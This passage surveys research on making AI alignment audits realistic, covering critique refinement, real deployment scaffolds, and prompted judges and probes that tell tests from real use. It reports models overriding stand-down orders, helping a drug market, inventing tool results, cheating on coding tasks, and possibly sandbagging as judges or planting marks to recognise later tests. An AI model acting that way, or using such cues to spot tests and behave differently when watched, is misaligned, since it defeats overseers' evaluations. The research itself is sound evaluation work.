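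This changes what counts as a good score for a high-stakes audit. If a judge looked only at the stakes, always picking the less harmful transcript as real and guessing when both were harmful, a flawless simulation of a harmful situation would win about half its comparisons with the ten harmful conversations and lose to the other twenty. Its win rate would be 17%, which is about what the rewritten shutdown audits scored. Their low win rates could therefore reflect a poor simulation, a reference sample with few comparable situations, or both. The win rate of real high-stakes transcripts against the same sample would be a fairer target than 50%.

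The pairwise method did better than the alternatives Kissane and colleagues tried. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), and counted how often the target said it suspected a test. By both measures, the library made audits more realistic. But the ratings clustered around a few values, and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests. The pairwise win rate varied more smoothly, which makes it easier to see whether a small change helped.

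They also tried asking the judge to find one audit among many real transcripts, but gave this up because long agent transcripts made it expensive. The judge also sometimes relied on coincidences, such as the audit being longer than the mostly short WildChat conversations around it.

### Revising every message before sending it

A library of real material gives a one-off gain. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, developed a method that improves further as it uses more computing power. They call it critique refinement, and it works on each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it:

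1. The auditor drafts an action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A second copy of the target model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor writes a revised version.
4. Another copy of the target model compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.
5. The cycle repeats, and the winner goes into the conversation.

In the main version, four drafts go through two rounds of revision each, and the best version of each draft then competes in a knockout. Each turn takes 12 calls to the auditor, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons. An audit costs 18 to 29 times as much as a plain one, and for Sonnet 4.6 the cost rises from $0.93 to about $19.

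Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this on 149 of Petri's standard seeds. Each target model also judged its own audits. The reference sample was 20 Claude Code sessions and 20 WildChat conversations. The table gives the win rates, the minimum TV before and after, and the direction of change in Petri's score for concerning behaviour.

| Target and judge | Plain Petri | With critique refinement | Minimum TV | Concerning behaviour |
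|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.55 → 0.28 | Rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.80 → 0.63 | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.86 → 0.65 | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.47 → 0.32 | Rose |

The win rate more than doubled for three of the four models but remained far below 50% for all four. The rows aren't directly comparable because each has a different judge and a different target.

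Adding rounds of revision helped much more than adding drafts. Sixteen rounds on a single draft raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing among up to eight unrevised drafts barely improved it. Ahlqvist and colleagues think this is because each critique removes a specific flaw, whereas a new draft is likely to contain similar flaws. They also spent a similar sum on plain audits with 235 turns instead of 30, and kept the most realistic branch. On Sonnet 4.6, that branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds.

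The model that criticises the drafts later judges the transcripts, so the method could simply be teaching the auditor to satisfy that judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues swapped the judges for two targets in their coding audits, so that GPT-5.5 judged the audits of Opus 4.8 and vice versa. The win rates changed, but critique refinement still beat plain Petri. This rules out the possibility that the improvement depends on one particular judge, although two language models may well share blind spots that a trained classifier would not have.

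### Putting the target in its real software

For coding audits, Ahlqvist and colleagues also built DISH, which runs the target inside Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, the same software people use it with. The system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are therefore real, but the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results.

On 24 coding seeds, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it added one or two percentage points, which could be chance with so few seeds. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

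Some of the low scores may come from the layout of the transcripts rather than their content. The judge received the transcripts as raw data. Those of GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI use the layout of OpenAI's interface, while the Claude Code sessions in the reference sample use Anthropic's. A judge could guess the source from the layout alone.

### The same task with invented tool results

Most of the 24 seeds set up dramatic situations, so the task may again reveal which transcripts are simulated. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore adapted the reruns used by Souly and colleagues. They took 50 real Claude Code sessions and gave the auditor the first user message of each as its seed. They ended every transcript before the second user message, so each contained one request followed by the agent's work.

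This comparison comes close to isolating the tool results, because the request is nearly the same on both sides and there is no later conversation with the user. With DISH, the system prompt and tool definitions are also real. The remaining differences are mainly in the agent's actions and the tool outputs, which a computer produced in one transcript and a language model invented in the other.

The judge could still easily spot the audits when it compared each rerun with the original session for the same task. DISH and critique refinement each usually improved the win rate, but neither reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Combining them gave no consistent further gain. The judge had the general prompt, which doesn't mention tool results. Ahlqvist and colleagues also wrote a prompt that tells the judge to look for an environment simulated by a language model, and with it the judge might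 spot the audits even more often.

The conversion to TV doesn't work for matched pairs, so the table uses a second comparison, in which Ahlqvist and colleagues set every rerun against all 50 real sessions:

| Target and judge | Plain Petri | Minimum TV | With critique refinement | Minimum TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 0.03 | 51.4% | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 0.21 | 33.1% | 0.19 |
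| Opus 4.7 | 21.8% | 0.34 | 32.9% | 0.19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 14.1% | 0.47 | 27.1% | 0.26 |

Haiku 4.5, the smallest of these models, found almost no difference between plain Petri and real sessions. Opus 4.8 was right 86% of the time on the same 50 tasks. Each model judged its own runs, so differences in the transcripts may explain part of the gap, but the more capable models are probably also better judges. A near-chance result like the one Souly and colleagues got on ordinary tasks may therefore not hold for the next generation of models, as they expected.

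### What critique refinement does to the test

Making an audit more realistic can make it less faithful to its seed. Ahlqvist and colleagues had two judge models score how faithfully each audit carried out its seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Critique refinement lowered this score for every target, modestly for three of them but from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5.

In its own audits, GPT-5.5 was the target, critiqued the drafts, and chose between them. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave each of these roles in turn to Opus 4.8, on the ten seeds where the problem had been worst. Faithfulness recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 mentioned the seed's specific purpose in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so its advice more often steered the auditor away from the test. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to comment on high-stakes actions, which protected the test but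 made the audits somewhat less realistic.

The gains in realism did not depend on this drift, since they persisted when Ahlqvist and colleagues kept only the seeds on which critique refinement had been about as faithful as plain Petri. But an audit can stay on topic and still become easier or harder for the target, so the judges also rated what the auditor had written. For every target, the harmful intent became less obvious, the pressure to act fell and the build-up became slower. The share of GPT-5.5's audits that ran to the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72%.

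### Whether realism changes what the target does

The concerning-behaviour scores changed for every target, but this may not show that realism matters. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the changes to particular transcripts, which show how much the scenarios themselves had changed.

In one seed, GPT-5.5 monitors emissions at a power station. In the plain audit, it finds illegal emissions and falsified reports, notifies the regulator without being asked, and later overrides an order to stand down. In the refined audit, emissions are within limits, nobody orders it to stand down, and the plant manager is available. GPT-5.5 raises one alert through the approved channel and leaves the reporting decision to management. Its score improved because nothing in the second version called for drastic action. Across all GPT-5.5 audits, the number with a high score for unrequested initiative fell from 13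 to 5.

Sonnet 4.6 moved in the opposite direction. One seed makes it the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the plain audit this role is explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refuses nine times. In the refined audit the system prompt resembles an ordinary online shop's, and the user writes like an ordinary customer. Sonnet 4.6 returns a ranked list of sellers, then realises its mistake one turn later. It may have complied because it no longer suspected a test, or because the harm was harder to see. The number of its audits that scored high for going along with such requests rose from 4 to 19, which fits both explanations.

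The scoring rules may also have contributed. Petri's instructions to the judge limit the score for anything a target does after it says it thinks it is in a role-play. Critique refinement made targets voice such suspicions less often, so the limit probably applied to fewer transcripts. The score could then rise even if the targets otherwise behaved the same way.

Changing only the environment is a better test, and it had smaller effects. With DISH, concerning behaviour rose slightly for most targets and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The largest change was Gemini 3.5 Flash's rise from 0.31 to 0.41. The targets voiced suspicion about as often as before, so DISH may not have changed their beliefs much.

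Kissane and colleagues' coding audits also changed mainly in their environment, and Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. When they repeated the experiment with the older Sonnet 3.7, which is known to cheat often, the rate rose slightly, with wide error bars. With 50 audits per condition, the margin of error on the difference between two rates can reach 20 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. The audits still lost about two-thirds of their comparisons with real sessions, so they could not show how a model behaves when it is nearly certain that it is in real use.

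Researchers could find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour even without a perfect simulation. As with the stray formatting marker, they could run the most realistic audits available with and without a known giveaway, such as a tool result in an impossible format. This comparison needs no reference sample, but it needs enough audits to detect a difference in what may be rare behaviour.

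## How reliable language models are as provenance classifiers

The audit studies measure realism by asking a language model which of two transcripts looks real. If the model misreads transcripts, favours one position in a pair or makes little effort, simulated audits look more realistic than they are. Several researchers have therefore tested language models on transcripts of known origin.

In most of these tests, the model judges whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or from deployment, which is slightly different from judging whether it is real or generated. Many of the evaluations are exam questions that people wrote. A model can classify a multiple-choice physics question as a test without detecting any features of model-written text, so the scores may not predict how well it identifies generated scenarios.

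### Classifying one transcript at a time

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, introduced the approach that later studies followed. They had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). They asked every model the same five questions, chosen from a pool of 28 based on how well the questions worked on GPT-4.1 and what they cost to run. The best AUC was 0.83 overall, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.42, and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, which implies a TV of at least 0.68. People reached an AUC of about 0.92, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). The model scores are for models of early 2025.

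Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, repeated the test on 500 of the chat transcripts with 37 open-weight models. Only 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The human figure probably reflects the restriction to chats. Models with two billion parameters or fewer were close to guessing. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added only about 0.07. A developer who uses a small open-weight model as the judge could therefore get a score near 0.5 on sets that a stronger model separates easily.

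Some of the better open models had mainly recognised the layout of tests. Devbunova had built a dataset that separates layout from purpose, with exam questions, ordinary user requests, user requests rewritten as exam questions, and conversational lines from a test of dialogue reasoning. The best AUC that Nayan and colleagues measured on this dataset was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.644 to 0.491, because both models classified almost anything in exam format as a test.

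### Fresh transcripts and questions chosen for each judge

EvalDetectBench changes Needham and colleagues' method in two main ways. It runs the agentic evaluations again for each model, so each judge reads transcripts of its own behaviour instead of old logs from another model. It also chooses the questions separately for each judge. It tries every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts, and keeps the combination with the highest AUC. A transcript's score is the share of those questions to which the judge answers "evaluation".

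The table gives the results for the three companies' models, with the minimum TV that each AUC implies.

| Company | Judges, from lowest to highest AUC | AUC | Minimum TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 | 0.34, 0.37, 0.42 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76, 0.87 | 0.31, 0.49 |

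Four open models from Chinese developers scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest of the twelve judges date from March 2026. Each company's newer models scored higher than its older ones, so models released since then would probably score higher.

Choosing questions separately for each judge, instead of using Needham and colleagues' five, raised the AUC by up to 0.08 for some judges and not at all for others. GPT-5.4's answers depended heavily on the wording. When asked whether a transcript's likely motivation was to get a practical task done or to measure the model, it almost never classified transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as tests. When asked whether someone had constructed the interaction to probe the model, it classified nearly all of them as tests.

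Judges can also weigh the same clue differently. One task was to build a profit-and-loss model in Excel, and the instructions added that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive. GPT-5.4 called the task practical, reasoning that real work also gets reviewed.

### The mix of chat and agentic transcripts

EvalDetectBench has 413 evaluation trajectories, of which 98 (24%) are agentic, and 333 deployment trajectories, of which 145 (44%) are agentic. The rest are chats. A classifier could use this difference. If it called every transcript with tools "deployment" and every chat "evaluation", its AUC would be 0.60.

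The judges aren't trained on the labels, so they can't directly learn that chats in this dataset are more often tests than agentic transcripts are. But the pipeline uses the labels to choose the judges' questions, on a sample with the same mix, and this would favor a question that makes a judge slightly more likely to call any chat a test. The mix could also lower the AUC if a judge tends to label long, tool-filled transcripts as tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report the AUC on the full set. Computing it separately for chats and agentic transcripts would remove the effect of the mix and show how much of the score comes from short exam questions.

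Results from a set that mixes easy and hard cases are also a poor guide to any one kind of scenario. Petri audits were the hardest of the 13 benchmarks to recognise. GPT-5.4 classified between 38% and 90% of them as tests, depending on the question, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro classified at least 94% as tests on every question.

### Which model wrote the replies

A transcript contains the agent's replies as well as the scenario, and both affect judges' scores. To measure this, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues took logged sessions between real users and six models, and had each of the six models judge all of them. Every judge scored the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment. Which model wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in scores. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with the judge's own model barely changed this.

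They then cut each conversation down to the user's first message and one reply. With the original model's reply, transcripts from Opus 4.5 looked the least like tests. When the judge wrote the reply instead, the ranking reversed, and the same users' requests looked the most like tests. Claude's writing style had influenced the judges more than the difference in tasks had.

If a developer compares a simulated audit of one model with logged sessions of another, the agent's style can make the audit look more or less realistic, even if the scenario is identical. The safest comparison uses the same model for both the audit and the logged sessions.

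The experiment also shows that the judges' raw answers are badly calibrated. All the conversations came from real use, yet the judges' average score for "evaluation" was about 0.5. A judge can still have a good AUC, which depends only on ranking, but a developer can't assume that the share of transcripts the judge calls tests is accurate.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues offer a correction that shifts each deployment score a tenth of the way towards the pattern for the judge's own model family. It raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.07, but part of that gain may be an artefact. Five yes-or-no questions allow only six scores, so many evaluation and deployment transcripts tie. The correction moves only the deployment scores, and if it lowers a tied score slightly, the tie becomes a correct ranking even though the judge is no better. The table above therefore uses the uncorrected figures.

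### What happens when the judge sees two transcripts

The realism win rate comes from showing the judge a pair. In 2026, Menon tested how much the result depends on how the pair is presented. The test used ten Petri audits of Haiku 4.5, five about resisting shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring, and ten technical conversations from WildChat. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 judged every pair three times in each order.

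Both judges favoured the transcript that came second. The audits' win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second than when they came first with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and 7 to 9 points higher with Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one audit "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but described it as genuine research work when it came second.

Menon also had the judges rate each transcript alone from 0 (synthetic) to 10 (real). Every real conversation had a higher average rating than every audit, so by these ratings the audits' win rate would be 0%. In the paired test, averaged over both presentation orders, Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit as more real in 28% to 45% of comparisons, and Opus 4.5 in 4.4% to 7%.

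Showing each pair in both orders, as Menon recommends, makes the test fair to both sides but does not remove the error from position bias. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in a share q of comparisons and is right in all the others. The audit then wins a share q of comparisons when it comes second and none when it comes first, so the gap between the two orders is q and the average win rate is q/2. For Opus 4.5, this would give a win rate of about 4%, which is most of what Menon measured. For Sonnet 4.5, it would give 15% to 22%, so something else must also have contributed.

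A win rate equals 1 − AUC only if the judge gives each transcript a fixed score and picks the higher one. Menon's judges evidently did not, since Sonnet 4.5's ratings separated the two small samples perfectly, while its win rates of 28% and 45% imply a TV of at least 0.25 and 0.05. The minimum TV from a win rate is still valid, but it can be far below the true TV. Changes in the win rate are also harder to interpret, because a rise from 5% to 30% may mean that the audits became more realistic, or that the judge became less sure and relied more on position. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that judges' preferences were sometimes circular, which also suggests that judges lack a fixed score.

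Menon's results don't show that ratings of single transcripts are better in general. The audits were coding sessions with tool calls, while the WildChat conversations were shorter chats, so the ratings may have separated the two by format. In Kissane and colleagues' study, where the reference sample consisted of agent sessions, single ratings sometimes rated real sessions as certain to be tests. Menon's samples were also small, and both judges came from one company.

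Few studies compare a judge's ratings with human ratings. Ahlqvist and colleagues did so for their score of how openly the target voices suspicion that it is in a test, but not for the realism win rate. One researcher rated 65 transcripts without knowing which model or method had produced them. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.82 for Opus 5 but only 0.25 for GPT-5.4, which the team considered unusable for this purpose.

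### Linear probes

A linear probe classifies texts using a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, rather than its answers to a prompt. The researcher collects activations for examples from both sources and fits a simple classifier to them, usually logistic regression. The probe is a trained provenance classifier that uses a language model to turn each text into features.

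A probe can score very well without having learned the intended distinction. Devbunova trained one on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, with exam questions as the evaluation class and chat requests of matched length as the deployment class. It classified almost all texts in both classes correctly. But when a language model rewrote the chat requests as exam questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. It also didn't classify any line from the dialogue test as an evaluation. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone, without the exam layout, barely changed its classifications.

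Training a second probe on all four kinds of text reduced the error on the rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the probe can learn the purpose of a text once the layout no longer indicates it. The evidence for this is limited because the second probe was tested on examples from the same four collections it was trained on, so it may have learned to recognise each collection instead.

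The more worrying result for safety work is that both probes classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, even though these sets of harmful requests exist only to test models. A probe trained on exam questions would therefore have classified a pool of such prompts as entirely natural.

Probes can also detect information in a model's activations that its answers don't reflect. Nayan and colleagues report that probes kept an AUC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance. Devbunova's results suggest, however, that a probe may reach such a score through features that have little to do with the prompt's purpose.

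### What each kind of classifier needs

| Classifier | What it needs | What it tends to miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the text | Many examples from both sources, with a held-out part | Rare differences, if real examples are scarce; it may rely on trivial features such as file format |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples and access to a model's activations | Anything absent from its training contrast, such as harmful requests |
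| Prompted judge | Access to a model, and a few labelled examples to choose the question | Patterns across a whole set; its answers vary with wording and order |

A prompted judge sees only one or two transcripts at a time. If a generator gives every dangerous file a name with "confidential" in it, no single transcript looks odd, so the judge has little reason to flag it. A trained classifier would learn the pattern from a few dozen examples. The judge has the advantage when there are only 20 real sessions to learn from, because it already has general knowledge of how mailboxes, codebases and users behave. It can also give reasons, although Menon's example suggests that they may change with the order of the transcripts.

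Only the company that owns a closed model can run probes on its activations. Outside researchers can probe an open model instead, but the probe measures what that model represents, which may be less than a stronger judge can detect.

### Tuning a generator against its own judge

Developers can use a classifier's realism scores to improve their scenarios by generating several versions of each and keeping the one that scores highest. But each score reflects both real differences and the classifier's mistakes, so selection favours versions whose flaws the classifier misses as well as more realistic ones. After enough selection, the classifier may be unable to tell generated scenarios from real ones, even though a different classifier could still do so easily.

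*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) tuned prompts against an existing linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The probe separates test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of 0.816. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each of 371 role-play scenarios that tempt a model to deceive seven times to make it more natural, and the researchers kept the version that the probe scored as most like deployment. This raised the share of prompts above the probe's threshold from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random rewording raised it to 15.1%.

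Xiong and colleagues then ran six models on both versions and found that deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average. The abstract of *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* on the NeurIPS site gives a fall of about 12 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The fall was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose activations the probe reads. They acknowledge that the probe may have given Llama a "home field advantage".

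The rewriting also changed the task. In one original scenario, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline, and a manager asks why. In the selected version, the user is the employee and asks what to tell the manager. Claude Opus 4.1 invented a technical excuse in the first case and recommended honesty in the second. Playing a character who lies differs from advising a person to lie, so the fall in deception doesn't show that the model behaves better when it believes a situation is real. The researchers checked by hand that all the rewrites kept the original intent, but evidently accepted the change of role. The probe could not flag it because it only scored how much a prompt resembled deployment.

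Selection can mislead even if the judge has no blind spots, because each score rests on a few comparisons. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured this effect in the long, many-branched audits that they tested as an alternative to critique refinement. They compared each branch with 20 real transcripts and picked the most realistic branch. One analysis used the same 20 transcripts to choose the branch and to calculate its win rate. The other used half of them to choose the branch and the other half to calculate its win rate, averaged over all 63,504 balanced splits.

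| Target and judge | Plain Petri | Best branch, same transcripts | Best branch, separate transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 25.8% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.2% |

For Sonnet 4.6, about half of the apparent gain over plain Petri survived. For Opus 4.8, none of it did.

Using separate reference transcripts removes the effect of lucky comparisons but not the judge's consistent errors, because the same judge repeats them on new transcripts. Accounting for those errors requires a judge that wasn't used in the tuning. Swapping the judges between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 was one such check, and critique refinement passed it. A stricter check would be to train a new classifier to distinguish the finished audits from real sessions, since it could detect flaws the tuning left behind.

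Tuning can also overshoot parity, which is a 50% preference rate. In an earlier version of critique refinement, Haiku 4.5 preferred its own plain audits to real transcripts in 66% of pairs, and eleven rounds of refinement raised this to 83%. Reversing Haiku 4.5's answers would then give a judge that is right 83% of the time, so the minimum TV rose from 0.18 to 0.42. The refined audits had become easier to tell from real transcripts because they fit Haiku 4.5's standard of realism better than real transcripts do.

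Using the model under test as the judge, as critique refinement does, adds another risk. The model could deliberately approve drafts that contain a sign only it knows, so that it can recognise later tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no reasoning of this kind, but they did not investigate the possibility.

### A judge that does not try

According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, asking a model directly whether a transcript is a test should show the most it can detect if two assumptions hold. One is that the question doesn't itself make the model suspicious. The AUC stays the same if the question raises every transcript's score equally, but it can be distorted if the question raises suspicion mainly about ambiguous deployment transcripts.

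The other assumption is that the model answers honestly and does its best. Models can deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and a model might have a reason to do so when the question is whether it can recognise a test. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, nobody has tested this assumption for such questions.

A high AUC is therefore stronger evidence that two sets of transcripts differ than an AUC near 0.5 is that they are alike. A judge with an AUC of 0.9 on enough held-out transcripts has found a real difference. An AUC of 0.5 may mean that the sets are alike, but the judge may also have been too weak, received a badly worded question, favoured one position, or deliberately underperformed.

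Researchers can narrow this down by adding transcripts with known flaws, such as an impossible timestamp or a tool result that contradicts an earlier one, and checking whether the judge marks them as simulated. If it misses these, its score near 0.5 on the other transcripts is weak evidence that they resemble real ones. Passing the check rules out carelessness better than it rules out sandbagging, since a model hiding its ability could report the obvious flaws and ignore the subtle ones. A small classifier trained from scratch on the same transcripts cannot deliberately underperform, so it is worth running one alongside a prompted judge even when real sessions are scarce.

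## Checks against records of deployed systems

A simulated audit can look real to a judge and still give a wrong estimate of how often a model misbehaves with real users. Checking the estimate requires records of the same model in use, which usually only its developer has. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced such a check in June, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) described it in full in July in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They measured how well a model can tell simulated runs from real ones and how closely the rates of misbehaviour in the two agree.

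### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, starts from conversations that users had with the current model:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that turn up to the list of known kinds.
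4. Have a grader model count how many replies show each kind of misbehaviour. These shares are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

A replayed conversation is naturalistic up to the last user message. The old model's earlier replies stay in place, even where the new model would have answered differently. In ordinary chat, only the final reply and the results of any tools the model uses to write it are new. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns but saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

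The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with four of OpenAI's reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from other companies' software, so it covers only part of real use.

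### How well GPT-5.2 recognised the replays

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 whole transcripts, one at a time, and asked whether each was ordinary production traffic or an evaluation. GPT-5.2 had also written the replies in every transcript. The last column gives the minimum total variation distance (TV).

| Transcripts | Share that GPT-5.2 called evaluations | Minimum TV from real conversations |
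|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | – |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.003 |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.93 |

The traditional evaluations included tests for scheming, tests for cheating on coding tasks, and public programming and mathematics benchmarks. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that it recognised them mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations that it mistook for evaluations, users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

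The match between real and replayed conversations is reassuring but unsurprising. In both sets, real users wrote all the messages and GPT-5.2 wrote all the earlier replies. Only the last reply was new, and GPT-5.2 wrote that too. The result shows that the replay added no obvious flaw, but not that a provenance classifier would fail to tell replayed replies from originals. GPT-5.2 was asked only whether a transcript looked like an evaluation.

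Forecasting conditions are also slightly harder, because before release the new model has to continue conversations that contain its predecessor's replies. *EvalDetectBench* found that the author of the replies affects whether judges take a transcript for a test, so a replay on a predecessor's traffic might look a little less natural than this one.

Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs of suspicion. In 0.018% of real conversations, the model explicitly reasoned that someone was evaluating its alignment, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs. In 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of those test runs, it reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it. On both measures, the rates in the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

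### Simulating the tools in coding sessions

Coding agent sessions are much harder to replay than chats. A session can contain hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, servers and other people's work, and many of the calls change them. A developer can rarely recreate the original state exactly. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harms the developer is trying to forecast, such as leaks or data loss.

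Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, make up the tool results. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. These were a random sample of the sessions for which the full state of the code was available. They then gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can return a plausible variation. It can also reproduce outages and failed connections, which matter because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour. This helps less when the new model takes a very different route.
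- **The codebase as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands in an isolated copy and return the real output, as long as they need no network or other outside resource.
- **A database of past tool calls and their results**, taken from other sessions, which the simulator can search to see what a tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services**, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

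A second GPT-5.4 model, the discriminator, tested realism. It saw the conversation so far and two versions of the final turn in random order, one original and one simulated, and had to pick the original. Without the aids, it picked the simulated turn in 11.6% of pairs. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, nearly the 50% expected from random guessing. Each aid raised this rate on its own, and the gains appeared to add up.

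These results followed eight rounds of tuning, in which AI agents alternately rewrote the simulator's prompt to fool the discriminator more often and the discriminator's prompt to detect the simulator's output. This is a better safeguard than tuning against a fixed discriminator, because the discriminator also improves. But GPT-5.4 was both simulator and discriminator, so a flaw that GPT-5.4 can't detect would remain after all eight rounds.

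The real turns came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the two versions differed in the agent as well as in the tool results. An average win rate of 49.5% can therefore hide errors that offset each other. For example, if the discriminator treated GPT-5.5's style as a sign of authenticity, this could offset tool results that looked wrong. The win rate also can't be converted into a TV, because the pairs are matched.

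In a similar matched comparison, neither of Ahlqvist and colleagues' methods reached 20% for Opus 4.8. Their auditor had only the user's first message to work from, while OpenAI's simulator had the old session and the code. That difference probably explains much of the gap, though the judges and agents also differed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a lower score for a newer model. In a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using a similar simulator, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook Astra's simulated turns for the real ones in 42.6% of pairs. On the same tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the win rate a better guide to how recognisable the simulation is, because the original traffic came from a mix of models. But a judge reading two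 finished turns and a model working inside one of them may notice different things, so the win rate can be not far below 50% even when the model suspects a test about 13 times as often as the models in the original sessions did.

### How accurate the forecasts were

According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that much would be 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three models), forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

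That correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are several hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates would get a high correlation. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with this baseline for GPT-5.4 and found no significant advantage (p = 0.66). The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds. These included 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rate had stayed about the same.

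The method also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content, which consist of difficult prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Across three releases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

The table shows four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

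| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

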